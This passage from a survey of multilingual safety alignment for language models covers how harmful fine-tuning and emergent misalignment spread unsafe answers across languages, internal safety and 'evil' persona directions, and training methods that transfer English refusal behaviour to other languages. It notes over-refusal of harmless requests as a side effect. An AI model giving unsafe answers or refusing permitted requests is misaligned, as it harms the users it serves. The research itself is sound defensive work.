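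Languages with little web text were not the most vulnerable. In the smallest Gemma and Llama models, the rate in the language of the training data rose more when that language had more resources (rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.84). The researchers' other ten correlations were not statistically significant, and the two above would not remain significant after a strict correction for twelve tests. Poor translations may also have affected the results. Native speakers rated 17% of the sampled Irish training examples inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language. The researchers also translated the answers back into English before scoring them, and these translations were accurate only 74% of the time for Irish and Tagalog.

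As the unsafe-answer rate rose, scores on a short knowledge test rose in Gemma 3 1B but fell in Llama 3.2 1B. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model is still safe because it still answers ordinary questions well.

These results are limited evidence that alignment is shared across languages. Fine-tuning on Hindi changes weights that the model also uses for English, so it could weaken English refusals even if the model had learned to refuse separately in each language. Emergent misalignment is better evidence, because a specific new behaviour appears in languages that were not in the harmful data.

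### Why a smaller internal shift can do more damage

Hawkins and colleagues then looked inside the models for an explanation. They computed a safety direction $v$ in the same way as a refusal direction, from 44 harmful and 44 ordinary English prompts. The shift caused by fine-tuning is

$$\Delta v = v_{\text{after}} - v_{\text{before}}$$

They reduced these shifts to two dimensions and measured their lengths. In five of the six models, English data caused the longest shift, yet the English-trained models often stayed closest to their original unsafe-answer rates. Data in other languages often caused shorter shifts but larger changes in behaviour.

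The distance the direction moved cannot show the damage by itself, because the damage also depends on which way it moved. Suppose the direction is (4, 0) before fine-tuning and refusal depends only on the first coordinate. Training that changes it to (4, 3) moves it 3 units but leaves the refusal signal intact. Training that changes it to (2, 0) halves the signal, even though it moves the direction only 2 units. This is compatible with the measurements, in which English data consistently moved the models to a different region than data in the other languages did.

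The researchers suggest that a small shift disturbs the model's safety without reorganising it, leaving the model uncertain, so each model family falls back on its own default. The smallest shifts came with the largest increases in unsafe answers in both Llama models, and with more refusals in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. Their account describes this pattern but does not explain why the families have opposite defaults. The two smallest models outside the Llama family showed no consistent relationship between shift size and behaviour. The English-trained models may account for much of the correlation by themselves, because they had the longest shifts and some of the smallest changes in behaviour.

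Another possible reason for the uneven damage is that safety depends partly on different layers in different languages. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, strengthened and weakened each layer of Llama 3.1 8B in turn and counted how many safe answers it gave in 18 languages. Layer 8 mattered in many of them, but layers 12 to 14 stood out for Japanese and Korean, and layers 18, 19 and 29 for Dutch. Fine-tuning that mainly changes layer 13 could therefore weaken safety in Korean with almost no effect on Dutch.

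They used this finding to build MMSafe, a filter for fine-tuning data. It compares the internal states that each example produces with those of known safe and unsafe answers, both at the common layer and at the layers specific to the example's language, and keeps the 20% of examples with the lowest risk. Models fine-tuned on these gave 61% fewer harmful answers on average than models fine-tuned on a random 20%. The reduction depended heavily on the data, averaging 39% for Aya, a general collection of multilingual instructions, and 82% for a collection of safety-related examples, by the paper's figures. The extra layers made less difference, as a similar filter that uses a single layer reduced harmful answers by 55% and did slightly better than MMSafe on Llama 3.1 8B.

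### Harmful characters transfer unequally

Most of these studies cannot show whether damage spreads equally in both directions. Evidence on this comes from persona vectors, which are activation directions for character traits. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* reports that Kim and Kang (2026), in *Cross-lingual transfer of evil vectors is directionally asymmetric*, found that vectors for an "evil" character transfer better from high-resource to low-resource languages than the reverse.

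Differences in the quality of the vectors could explain this. Computing a vector requires the model to play the character convincingly, and Qwen3-32B stayed fully in role far less often in low-resource languages. A vector from Swahili would then be noisier and have less effect in any language, including Swahili. Ivanova's results fit this explanation, since her refusal directions from Bashkir and Tajik did not work reliably even in those languages.

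Abilities can transfer unequally in the opposite way. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) measured how fine-tuning in one language affects performance in others. Fine-tuning in Hindi or Bengali helped other languages about as much as fine-tuning in most languages did, but Hindi and Bengali benefited less from fine-tuning in other languages. Low-resource languages may therefore pick up harmful traits from English more readily than useful skills. However, the two studies used different methods, and a direct comparison would need the same models and languages.

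Kim and Kang's result is about persona vectors, so it does not establish that harmful fine-tuning spreads in the same unequal way. Even within a single language, such vectors can have the opposite effect from what their names suggest. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, removing directions such as the "evil" vector from models raised their misalignment rates above 40%, while amplifying those directions brought the rates below 3%. To test whether harmful fine-tuning spreads unequally, researchers could fine-tune separate copies of Tiny Aya on the same harmful examples in English and in Hausa, then compare how much each copy's behaviour changes in the other language.

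### What tests in English miss

A developer who fine-tunes a model on Portuguese data and tests it only in English can miss most of the loss of safety. With the gentler training setting, fine-tuning on Portuguese data raised Gemma 3 1B's unsafe-answer rate by 6.6 points in English and 24.8 points in Portuguese. With Gemma 3 4B, a developer who tested only in English could conclude that safety had improved, although the model gave four times as many unsafe answers in Portuguese.

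Testing only in the language of the training data can also miss a loss of safety in other languages. Hindi data, for example, made Llama 3.2 1B safer in Hindi but less safe in English. Hawkins and colleagues recommend testing in several languages and taking particular care with small models, whose behaviour changed most. A smaller check on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using only English and Hindi data, also found effects that varied with the language. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, English data reduced safety in English more than Hindi data did, the reverse of the result for the 1B model.

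Their main experiment leaves out third languages, so it does not show how Portuguese data affects safety in Hindi, for example. It also does not show how English data affects safety in any other language. A developer would need to test every language its users write in, before and after fine-tuning, because the starting rates differ so much. The test would also need to include harmless requests, to catch failures like that of Qwen3 0.6B. Hawkins and colleagues have released their checked translations of the harmful requests, but these do not cover Hausa or Yoruba, in which the Tiny Aya study also found misalignment.

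## Using a model's English behaviour to train its other languages

In most experiments so far, researchers trained a model in one language and then looked for effects in others. Some newer methods try to produce those effects deliberately, by using the model's behaviour in English, where alignment is usually strongest, to train it in other languages. This is appealing because good and bad example responses are expensive to collect in a language like Bengali, while prompts are fairly easy to translate.

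### Scoring answers against the English instruction

*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* uses the implicit reward a model acquires through English DPO to rank its responses in other languages, whereas *CROCO* used a separate reward model. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 8B trained on English preference data. They machine-translated 3,000 prompts into Spanish, Russian, German and French, and the model wrote ten responses to each prompt in each language.

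To score a German response $y$, they paired it with the English version of the prompt, preceded by an instruction to answer only in German. If $x'$ is this combined English prompt, the score is

$$R(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x')} - \alpha |y|$$

where $\pi$ is the current model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the version before DPO and $|y|$ is the length of the response. The researchers set $\alpha$ separately for each language, so that winning and losing responses had about the same length on average. All ten responses have the same $x'$, so the unknown sum $Z$ does not affect their ranking.

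Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.004$, and the model has written two German responses. The longer one has 300 tokens and a log-probability of −180 under the current model and −200 under the reference. Its implicit reward is 0.1 × 20, or 2.0, and subtracting the length penalty of 0.004 × 300, or 1.2, leaves 0.8. The shorter one has 150 tokens and log-probabilities of −120 and −135, so it scores 1.5 − 0.6, or 0.9. The shorter response is preferred only because of the length penalty.

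The highest- and lowest-scoring responses, $y_+$ and $y_-$, become a preference pair for the original German prompt $x$. The model then trains on

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(x, y_+, y_-) - \frac{\log \pi(y_+ \mid x)}{|y_+|}$$

The added likelihood term makes the winning response more probable, which DPO alone does not ensure. The trained model then generates ten new responses to each prompt for a second round.

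### Gains from implicit cross-lingual rewarding

The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge and a statistical correction for its preference for long answers.

| Language | Before preference training | After English DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.0% | 17.2% | 20.5% | 21.2% |
| Spanish | 6.3% | 11.3% | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Russian | 4.0% | 11.1% | 16.0% | 18.1% |
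| German | 3.7% | 10.2% | 14.5% | 17.9% |
| French | 4.7% | 11.6% | 17.1% | 17.1% |

The two rounds added 4.0 points in English and between 5.6 and 7.8 points in the other languages. Without the length correction, the average gain would be 12.7 points instead of 6.0, because responses became about a third longer despite the penalty.

The earlier English DPO raised the win rate by 5.0 to 7.1 points in the four other languages, compared with 8.2 points in English. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, English-only DPO hardly improved helpfulness in unseen languages. One possible reason for the difference is that Aya already had supervised fine-tuning in 23 languages, while this Llama model started with much weaker answers outside English and so had basic faults that English training could correct. The two studies also used different judges and comparisons.

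English improved in the two later rounds because the training set included English prompts, and the model's own reward chose the pairs for those too. The researchers consider this improvement crucial, since a better English model should be a better scorer. But when they started from a model trained with KTO instead of DPO, English hardly changed (from 15.0% to 15.2%), while Russian still rose by 5.4 points and German by 4.3. The other languages can therefore keep improving even when English does not.

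A further test suggests that the gains outside English did not come just from more English training. The researchers ran one round with different ways of scoring responses in the other languages and left the English pairs unchanged. Scoring responses against the English prompt raised win rates by 3.2 to 5.5 points. Scoring them against the prompt in its original language added 4.1 points in French and almost nothing in German. Translating the responses into English before scoring made results worse in every language except English.

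GPT-4o's judgements of the pairs show a similar pattern. On 100 pairs in each of the four other languages, GPT-4o picked the same winner as the cross-lingual score 65% of the time. Agreement fell to 56% when the score used the original prompt and to 47% when it used translated responses, which is no better than guessing. A separate reward model trained on human comparisons reached 62%, but 400 pairs are too few to distinguish this from 65%. If GPT-4o's judgements are taken as correct, roughly a third of the training pairs had the wrong winner, even though each pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten responses.

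According to the paper, the method should give a strong signal in any language, but its results in Swahili are weak. In a separate run, the win rate rose from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai and from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali, but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili. These figures have no length correction, so the real improvements may be smaller. The method can only choose among ten responses that the model has written, so if all ten are in poor Swahili, the chosen response will be too.

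### Matching the gap between safe and unsafe replies

A model's English behaviour can also set a numerical target for its other languages. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, took this approach to safety. (The name stands for multilingual reward gap optimization, and this is the method that Liang and colleagues compared with their weight edit.) It needs harmful requests, each with a safe reply $y_w$ and an unsafe reply $y_l$, in English and in the target languages. Zhao and colleagues took 100 English examples and machine-translated them into six languages. For each language $L$, they measured how strongly the model preferred the safe reply:

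$$g_L = \frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

Dividing by length matters because unsafe replies are often longer than refusals. This gap depends directly on each reply's probability because, unlike the implicit reward in DPO, it does not involve a reference model.

The table compares the gap with the failure rate on 100 harmful requests, before any new training. A failure is any answer other than a meaningful refusal, including an irrelevant answer.

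| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, gap | Failures | Gemma 2 9B, gap | Failures | Qwen2.5 7B, gap | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9% | 2.32 | 0% | 1.87 | 13% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22% | 0.69 | 9% | 1.81 | 9% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15% | 0.76 | 4% | 0.78 | 20% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50% | 0.44 | 14% | 0.69 | 21% |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55% | 0.42 | 24% | 0.14 | 69% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57% | 0.41 | 26% | 0.20 | 98% |

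Within each model, languages with larger gaps almost always had fewer failures. Both measures also depend on how well the model knows the language, so this does not show that widening the gap makes a language safer. The training method is a better test of whether it does.

MPO adjusts the model until its gap in the target language resembles its original gap in English for the same pair. It minimises the average of

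$$L = \left(\beta g_L - g_{\text{en}}\right)^2 + \lVert h_{\text{en}} - h_{\text{en}}^{\text{ref}} \rVert^2$$

The English gap $g_{\text{en}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the original model, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The second term is a penalty that keeps $h_{\text{en}}$, the internal state at the end of the English request, close to its original value so that the model's English does not get worse.

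### Why a gap may be a steadier target than a score

Suppose in English a safe reply has an average log-probability of −0.8 per token and an unsafe reply has −2.4, a gap of 1.6. In Swahili, the figures are −2.0 and −2.1, a gap of 0.1. If $\beta$ is 1, the first term of the loss is (0.1 − 1.6)², or 2.25.

Both Swahili replies are improbable, mostly because the model predicts Swahili poorly. Training the safe reply to match the English score of −0.8 would require the model to predict Swahili as well as it predicts English. To match the English gap between the two replies, the safe reply only has to become sufficiently more probable than the unsafe one, for example by moving the two scores to −1.9 and −3.5. Subtracting one reply's score from the other's removes the effect of whatever makes both improbable, such as the rarity of the language or an awkward translation style, but not the effect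 of an error in only one reply.

DPO also trains on the gap between two replies, but its loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so it keeps pushing the replies apart even if a bad translation has made the supposedly unsafe one harmless. MPO trains the gap to match its English value and narrows it if it overshoots. This target varies from pair to pair, so if the gap between two replies is small in English, the target in Swahili is small too.

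Zhao and colleagues tested this last feature by giving every pair the same target. A target of 1.58, the average English gap, brought only limited gains in safety. Larger targets made the model safer but badly damaged its general abilities.

On MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, MPO reduced Llama 3.1 8B's average failure rate from 31.9% to 6.0%, compared with 14.7% for DPO and 11.5% for ORPO. The difference was largest in Swahili, where MPO reduced the rate from 37.8% to 10.8%, while DPO reduced it only to 37.1%. MPO reduced Gemma 2 9B's average rate by less, from 11.0% to 6.8%.

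However, Llama's failure rate also fell in English, from 14.6% to 2.2%, and its rates in Chinese and Arabic ended below 2%, far lower than the original English rate. Like Liang and colleagues' edit, the training must have made the model more cautious in general, as well as bringing the languages closer together.

Without the length adjustment, the average failure rate was 45.1%, higher than before training. Removing the penalty that protects English lowered the average failure rate slightly, to 4.9%, but also reduced the model's conversation score from 5.25 to 4.86 out of 10. Most of that drop was in the other languages, although the penalty applies only to English.

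### Teaching from the full output distribution

MPO and the usual preference methods need example replies in the target language. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own output instead. In self-distillation, the same model acts as both teacher and student, and the teacher gets extra information. For a harmful request in Bengali, for example, the student gets only the Bengali text. The teacher also gets the request in English and an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Bengali.

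Either copy can write the answer used for training. In the on-policy version the student writes it, and in the off-policy version the teacher does. At every token, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's, while the teacher stays frozen. The loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} w_t \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Vert\, p_T(\cdot \mid x, x_{\text{en}}, C, y_{<t})\big)$$

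Here $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the probabilities the student and teacher models assign, $x$ is the request in the target language, $x_{\text{en}}$ is its English version, $C$ is the instruction, and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

The weights $w_t$ direct training towards the tokens that decide whether the model refuses. Before rescaling, each weight is a product:

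$$w_t = \left(1 - \frac{H_K}{\log K}\right)\big(1 - p_S(y_t^*)\big)$$

$H_K$ is the entropy, or spread, of the teacher's probabilities over its $K$ most likely tokens, with $K = 32$ in the main experiments. The first factor is 1 when the teacher puts all its probability on one token and 0 when all 32 are equally likely. The second factor increases the weight when the student gives a low probability to $y_t^*$, the teacher's most likely token.

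Suppose the first factor is 0.9 for two tokens. If the student gives the teacher's choice a probability of 20% at one and 95% at the other, the weights are 0.72 and 0.045, so the token where the student differs more from the teacher counts 16 times as much.

The formula doesn't refer to safety, so it works only to the extent that confident disagreement tends to occur at safety-relevant tokens. GPT-4o labelled 1,000 answers per model, and its labels suggest a modest tendency. In Qwen-3-8B, safety-relevant tokens had an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.11 for the others. Weighting all tokens equally worked almost as well. In on-policy training of that model, the average failure rate was 11.1% with equal weights and 10.0% with the formula. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the extra information given to the teacher.

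### Self-distillation against its baselines

Qin and colleagues trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested in those languages and six unseen ones (Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese). The table shows failure rates on MultiJail, which again count both unsafe and invalid answers. SDRRL is an older distillation method that translates the model's English answers and trains on the translations.

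| Method | Qwen-3-8B, Italian | Bengali | Swahili | All ten | Llama-3-8B, Italian | Bengali | Swahili | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 14.0% | 22.2% | 94.9% | 21.7% | 22.5% | 14.0% | 69.5% | 21.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.0% | 8.9% | 96.2% | 17.1% | 3.5% | 1.6% | 50.8% | 8.5% |
| DPO | 8.9% | 15.6% | 94.9% | 19.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 53.3% | 8.4% |
| MPO | 1.9% | 10.8% | 72.4% | 12.4% | 7.6% | 22.2% | 14.9% | 11.8% |
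| SDRRL | 4.4% | 8.3% | 77.1% | 14.2% | 6.7% | 11.8% | 28.3% | 12.6% |
| Self-distillation, off-policy | 1.6% | 4.8% | 63.8% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 0.6% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| Self-distillation, on-policy | 1.9% | 3.8% | 67.6% | 10.0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 4.1% | 2.0% |

Both versions of self-distillation had lower average failure rates than every baseline, in all four models and on both sets of requests. Each pass through the data takes longer than with DPO because the model has to write answers during training. But when each method had 30 minutes on one processor, self-distillation still reached a lower failure rate in Qwen-3-8B (11.0%) than DPO did (20.5%).

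Self-distillation's lead over SDRRL depends partly on the judge. When GPT-4o judged the answers to the other set of requests, Qwen-3-8B averaged 6.5% with off-policy self-distillation and 9.1% with SDRRL. When GPT-5.5 judged the same answers, the order reversed, with 4.8% for off-policy self-distillation and 4.6% for SDRRL, though the on-policy version was still ahead at 4.2%. Self-distillation kept its large advantage over DPO under all three judges.

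Some baselines also damaged the models. Supervised fine-tuning reduced Llama's score on a multilingual knowledge test from 48.2% to 17.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. On-policy self-distillation left the score at 48.2%.

MPO performed worse here than in its own paper. On MultiJail, it had a lower average failure rate than DPO in only one of the four models, and it made Llama-3-8B less safe in Bengali. The data may have put it at a disadvantage. MPO compares the gaps on the assumption that the pairs in the two languages have the same meaning, but GPT-4o generated the replies in the language of each request, so the English and Bengali pairs were not translations of each other.

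### Why Swahili barely moved in Qwen-3-8B

DPO reduced Qwen-3-8B's failure rate in Italian from 14.0% to 8.9% but left it at 94.9% in Swahili. Neither language was in the training data, so absence from that data cannot explain the difference. The Swahili figure probably does not mean that Qwen gives dangerous advice in Swahili 95% of the time.

After off-policy self-distillation, 57.1% of the Swahili answers were invalid and only 6.7% were unsafe. Qin and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for DPO, but they print one example, in which a user asks in Swahili about selling a daughter for sex. The original model and the DPO model both treat this as a question about money for a wedding, then repeat a few Swahili words over and over. Qin and colleagues label both models' reasoning unsafe, although it shows a failure to understand the request. The self-distilled model identifies the harm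 in its English reasoning, but its Swahili answer is still nonsense.

This example suggests problems with both reading and writing, and other results in the paper support that. When the untrained model was given the English request and told to reason in English, it failed an average of 5.7% of the time across the ten languages. Even if every failure was in Swahili, the Swahili rate would have been 57%, far below 94.9%. The English text therefore helped considerably, though the model may have written some of these refusals in English.

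Qwen seems to have particular difficulty writing Swahili, and weak understanding does not fully explain its invalid answers. Llama-3-8B scores slightly lower than Qwen on Swahili tests of knowledge and mathematics, yet the paper reports few invalid answers outside the Qwen models.

The judge is a less likely cause. Repeated phrases are easy to recognise as invalid, and human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on over 97% of a sample of answers. However, the sample contained only answers from the self-distilled models, and the annotators read English translations. Counting invalid answers as failures, as Ivanova's compliance measure also does, matters more.

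Llama-3-8B provides clearer evidence of transfer to Swahili. DPO left its Swahili failure rate at 53.3%, while on-policy self-distillation reduced it to 4.1% without any training requests in Swahili.

### Ranking four responses in one chain

The remaining method is about general helpfulness, and it also tries to stop models from answering in the wrong language. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, propose cross-lingual ranking preference optimization, or CRPO. For each prompt in the target language, it uses four responses, a preferred and a rejected one in each of the two languages. The desired order is

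$$y_w^{\text{target}} \succ y_w^{\text{en}} \succ y_l^{\text{target}} \succ y_l^{\text{en}}$$

so a good Swahili answer to a Swahili prompt comes first, followed by a good English answer, a poor Swahili one and a poor English one. Four responses make six pairs, and the model trains on all of them:

$$L = (1-\alpha)L_{\text{NLL}} + \alpha\sum_{i \succ j}\Delta_{ij}\big[-\log\sigma(s_i - s_j)\big]$$

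Here $s_i$ is the implicit reward of response $i$ for the target-language prompt. The term in brackets is therefore the DPO loss for one pair, and $L_{\text{NLL}}$ is a likelihood term for the best target-language response. The weight $\Delta_{ij}$ grows with the difference in value between the two responses. In the main version, it is also larger when the model currently ranks them close together, so for the same difference in value, a pair of adjacent responses gets about five times the weight of a pair at opposite ends of the ranking.

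CLO, an earlier pairwise method, treats the target-language response as the winner and the English one as the loser. Lee and colleagues say this mainly teaches the model which language to answer in. CRPO also teaches it to tell good answers from bad ones within each language. The researchers compared the two methods using 3,000 translated examples per language, with a tenth held back for testing. They used ordinary DPO on English and target-language pairs as another baseline. The table shows length-corrected win rates against the same model after supervised fine-tuning alone.

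| Model | Method | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | DPO | 57.8% | 57.9% | 54.3% | 38.6% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | CLO | 56.4% | 53.8% | 51.2% | 44.5% | 33.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | CRPO | 64.2% | 63.8% | 63.0% | 44.1% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 60.2% | 59.2% | 65.0% | 46.2% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | CLO | 58.7% | 52.4% | 53.9% | 43.8% | 35.7% |
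| Llama 3 8B | CRPO | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.5% | 61.8% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 55.7% | 56.0% | 51.5% | 28.0% | 24.6% |
| Mistral 7B | CLO | 55.2% | 51.3% | 48.1% | 35.2% | 20.0% |
| Mistral 7B | CRPO | 62.8% | 66.8% | 62.9% | 50.8% | 48.7% |

CRPO beat CLO in 14 of the 15 comparisons and roughly matched it in the other, Swahili with Llama 2. The judge penalised answers in the wrong language, so part of CRPO's success could come from better language choice. But CLO trains that choice directly and usually did worse than ordinary DPO, which suggests that training on comparisons of quality mattered more. CRPO also gets more comparisons out of each training example, which may explain some of its advantage.

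In Swahili and Bengali, DPO and CLO made the answers worse, with win rates below 50% in every case. CRPO clearly improved only Llama 3's answers, had little effect on Mistral's and made Llama 2's worse. The judge, gpt-5-chat, had translated the training data, so it may favour answers in the style of its own translations, whichever method produced them.

CRPO uses English differently from the other methods. Its English responses come from an existing dataset, and its loss does not use the model's own judgement of English answers. The responses and their ranking do not depend on what the model has learned. The CRPO paper nevertheless argues that the method draws on preferences the model has already learned in English, and those preferences may make the English responses easier to rank.

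The order places a good English answer above a poor Swahili one. This makes sense for someone who reads both languages, but someone who reads only Swahili might prefer the Swahili one.

### Errors in the teacher and gaps in the student

Training a model on its own behaviour in one language can spread the faults in that behaviour to its other languages. Zhao and colleagues showed this by replacing English with a less safe language. When Llama 3.1 8B learned from its Bengali reward gap, the average failure rate rose from 31.9% to 58.2%, and the English rate more than doubled to 35.6%. Using Swahili raised the average to 44.5%. Zhao and colleagues write that Arabic, the second-safest language, brought no effective improvement, but their table shows that the average fell to 17.0%. Training from a fairly safe language can evidently still help, although Swahili became less safe in that run.

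Errors can also build up if the teacher changes during training. Qin and colleagues gradually moved the teacher towards the student. At the fastest rate they tested, Qwen-3-8B's average failure rate reached 35.5%, compared with 21.7% before training and 10.0% with a frozen teacher.

The trained student failed on only 2.0% of requests, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3-8B as the teacher. This doesn't quite fit the paper's claim that the teacher's ability strictly limits the method. Training on harmful requests may have made refusal more general in the student than in the teacher. If so, it may also have increased over-refusal. The paper mentions tests on harmless requests but doesn't report their results.

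A mistake that the model makes consistently in English is harder to correct. If it does not recognise a harm specific to Kenya in an English request, training on its English output cannot teach it to decline the same request in Swahili. These methods also carry over English-language judgements about what counts as harmful. Zhao and colleagues consider this reasonable because they regard safety rules as universal.

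These methods are useful only if the model already knows enough of the target language. LASA's detector had a similar limit. None of the methods supplies much new text in the target language. Implicit cross-lingual rewarding and self-distillation train on the model's own outputs, while MPO and CRPO use a few hundred or a few thousand translated examples. A model that writes Swahili as badly as Qwen-3-8B does would probably need further pretraining on Swahili first.

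## Training on several languages together so that they help one another

Some methods use a model's own English behaviour only as a guide for training it in other languages. Others train on several languages together, which may also improve the model's behaviour in English, or let training in a new language build on what the model has already learned from several others.

### Turning the quality gap into preference pairs

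*Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-improving* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents an early method of this kind. It used Llama 3 8B, which answers much better in English than in most other languages. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 gave the model's answers average scores of 9.60 out of 10 in English, 8.34 in Spanish, 4.69 in German and 2.21 in Russian.

The method turns this gap into preference pairs. The model answers the same question in English and in German, then translates each answer into the other language. For the German question, the translated English answer counts as better than the model's own German answer. For the English question, the model's own English answer counts as better than the translated German one:

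$$y^{\text{en}\to\text{de}} \succ y^{\text{de}} \quad \text{(German prompt)}, \qquad y^{\text{en}} \succ y^{\text{de}\to\text{en}} \quad \text{(English prompt)}$$

The model trains on both kinds of pair with DPO and a likelihood term, a combination that implicit cross-lingual rewarding later used. It then generates new pairs for a second round of training.

Nobody checks whether the supposedly better answer in a pair really is better. In a test on 100 pairs per language, GPT-4 agreed with the assumed order most often in Japanese (79%), the language in which the model being trained is weakest, followed by Russian (74%) and English (72%). It agreed on only 57% of the Spanish pairs, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

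The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. The last column is for supervised fine-tuning on the model's own translations of its English answers.

| Language | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24.9% | 30.1% | 34.1% | 21.9% |
| Spanish | 18.1% | 21.8% | 21.2% | 19.0% |
| Russian | 7.8% | 18.0% | 19.3% | 15.9% |
| German | 8.7% | 16.9% | 16.0% | 16.7% |
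| French | 14.2% | 17.5% | 20.3% | 18.2% |

English gained 9.2 points, more than any other language except Russian, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered its score by 3.0 points. Yang and colleagues attribute the English gain to the rejected answers, which show the model what to avoid.

Other tests suggest a smaller improvement in English. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 Turbo scores out of 10, English rose only from 8.20 to 8.30, while Russian rose from 5.86 to 7.37. In a separate experiment on mathematics, English accuracy rose from 70% to 72%, or five more problems out of 250. One possible reason is that every rejected English answer is a translation. The model may have learned to sound less translated, which could win comparisons without making its answers more useful.

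The method also improved performance in languages outside the training data. In Chinese, the trained model's wins against the original model exceeded its losses by 32.2 points, and the second round added a lead of 22.4 points over the first. Part of this transfer probably comes from the model answering in the prompt's language more often. Llama 3 often answered Russian and Japanese prompts in another language, but after the first round it did so less for Japanese, which was not in the training data. In mathematics, one round raised accuracy in five unseen languages by an average of 16.2 points, compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning.

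The training signal comes from the gap between the model's stronger and weaker languages, so it weakens as that gap closes. In the second round, win rates in Spanish and German fell slightly.

### Pulling translations of a prompt together

*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a consistency loss to ordinary preference training in one language. The loss trains the model to represent a prompt and its translations in the same way, so that what it learns to do with an English prompt should also apply to its Kurdish translation. The method needs no translated answers.

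For each of the $m$ versions of a prompt, they take the internal state at the last token, pass it through a small linear map and scale the result to length 1. These vectors become the columns of a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_m$. If all the vectors lie along one line, $\sigma_1$ equals $\sqrt{m}$ and the others are zero. The loss for one prompt is

$$L_{\text{cons}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\sigma_1/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \exp(\sigma_j/\tau)}, \qquad L = L_{\text{align}} + \lambda L_{\text{cons}}$$

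Here $L_{\text{align}}$ is the usual loss, such as DPO's, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added term, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the loss more sensitive to differences between the singular values.

For two languages whose vectors have cosine similarity $c \geq 0$, the singular values are $\sqrt{1+c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c}$. If the vectors are at right angles, both values are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the similarity is 0.92, the values are about 1.39 and 0.28, and with $\tau = 1$ the loss falls to 0.29.

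In principle, this loss can be low for the wrong reasons. The vectors could point in exactly opposite directions, since they would still lie along one line. The linear map trains together with the model, so it could also send every prompt to the same vector while the model stayed unchanged. The results suggest that neither happened. The table shows unsafe-answer rates on requests held back from the training dataset.

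| Model | Training | English | Chinese | Bengali | Swahili | Pashto | Kurdish | All ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 6.7% | 3.9% | 46.7% | 93.9% | 78.9% | 87.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DPO | 0.6% | 1.7% | 29.4% | 92.8% | 70.0% | 82.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DPO with consistency loss | 0.6% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 7.2% | 8.9% | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 4.4% | 4.4% | 7.8% | 5.6% | 58.9% | 81.1% | 18.2% |
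| Gemma 2 9B | DPO | 5.0% | 5.4% | 8.0% | 9.1% | 51.3% | 83.4% | 18.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | DPO with consistency loss | 1.7% | 1.6% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 3.5% |

(The paper gives 3.2% as the average in the last row, which does not match its figures for the ten languages.)

DPO alone hardly changed Qwen's answers in Swahili or Kurdish, but adding the consistency loss eliminated more than 90% of the unsafe answers. This is fairly direct evidence that refusal transfers better when a model represents prompts similarly across languages, though it is not conclusive, because the consistency loss also exposed the model to prompts in every language. Training on the same prompts without matching each one to its translations would show how much the matching matters.

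The model's answers to the same request also became more consistent across languages. Bu and colleagues measured how often the answers in two languages were either both safe or both unsafe. For Qwen, this rate was 50% before training, 54% after DPO and 97% with the consistency loss. But a model that refused every request would score 100%. The main evaluations cover only safety and multiple-choice knowledge, so they would not show whether the loss also made the model more likely to refuse harmless Kurdish prompts.

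The training prompts covered all ten languages, so the table does not show strict zero-shot transfer. The paper reports that safety also improved in languages with no training prompts.

### Learning a good starting point

Consistency training uses prompts in every language the developer wants to cover. But a developer may later want to add a language with only a few preference pairs. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with meta-learning, which trains a model to learn new tasks quickly. It treats each language as a task and applies model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a general method from 2017, to preference training.

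Their version for DPO, MAML-DPO, repeats four steps:

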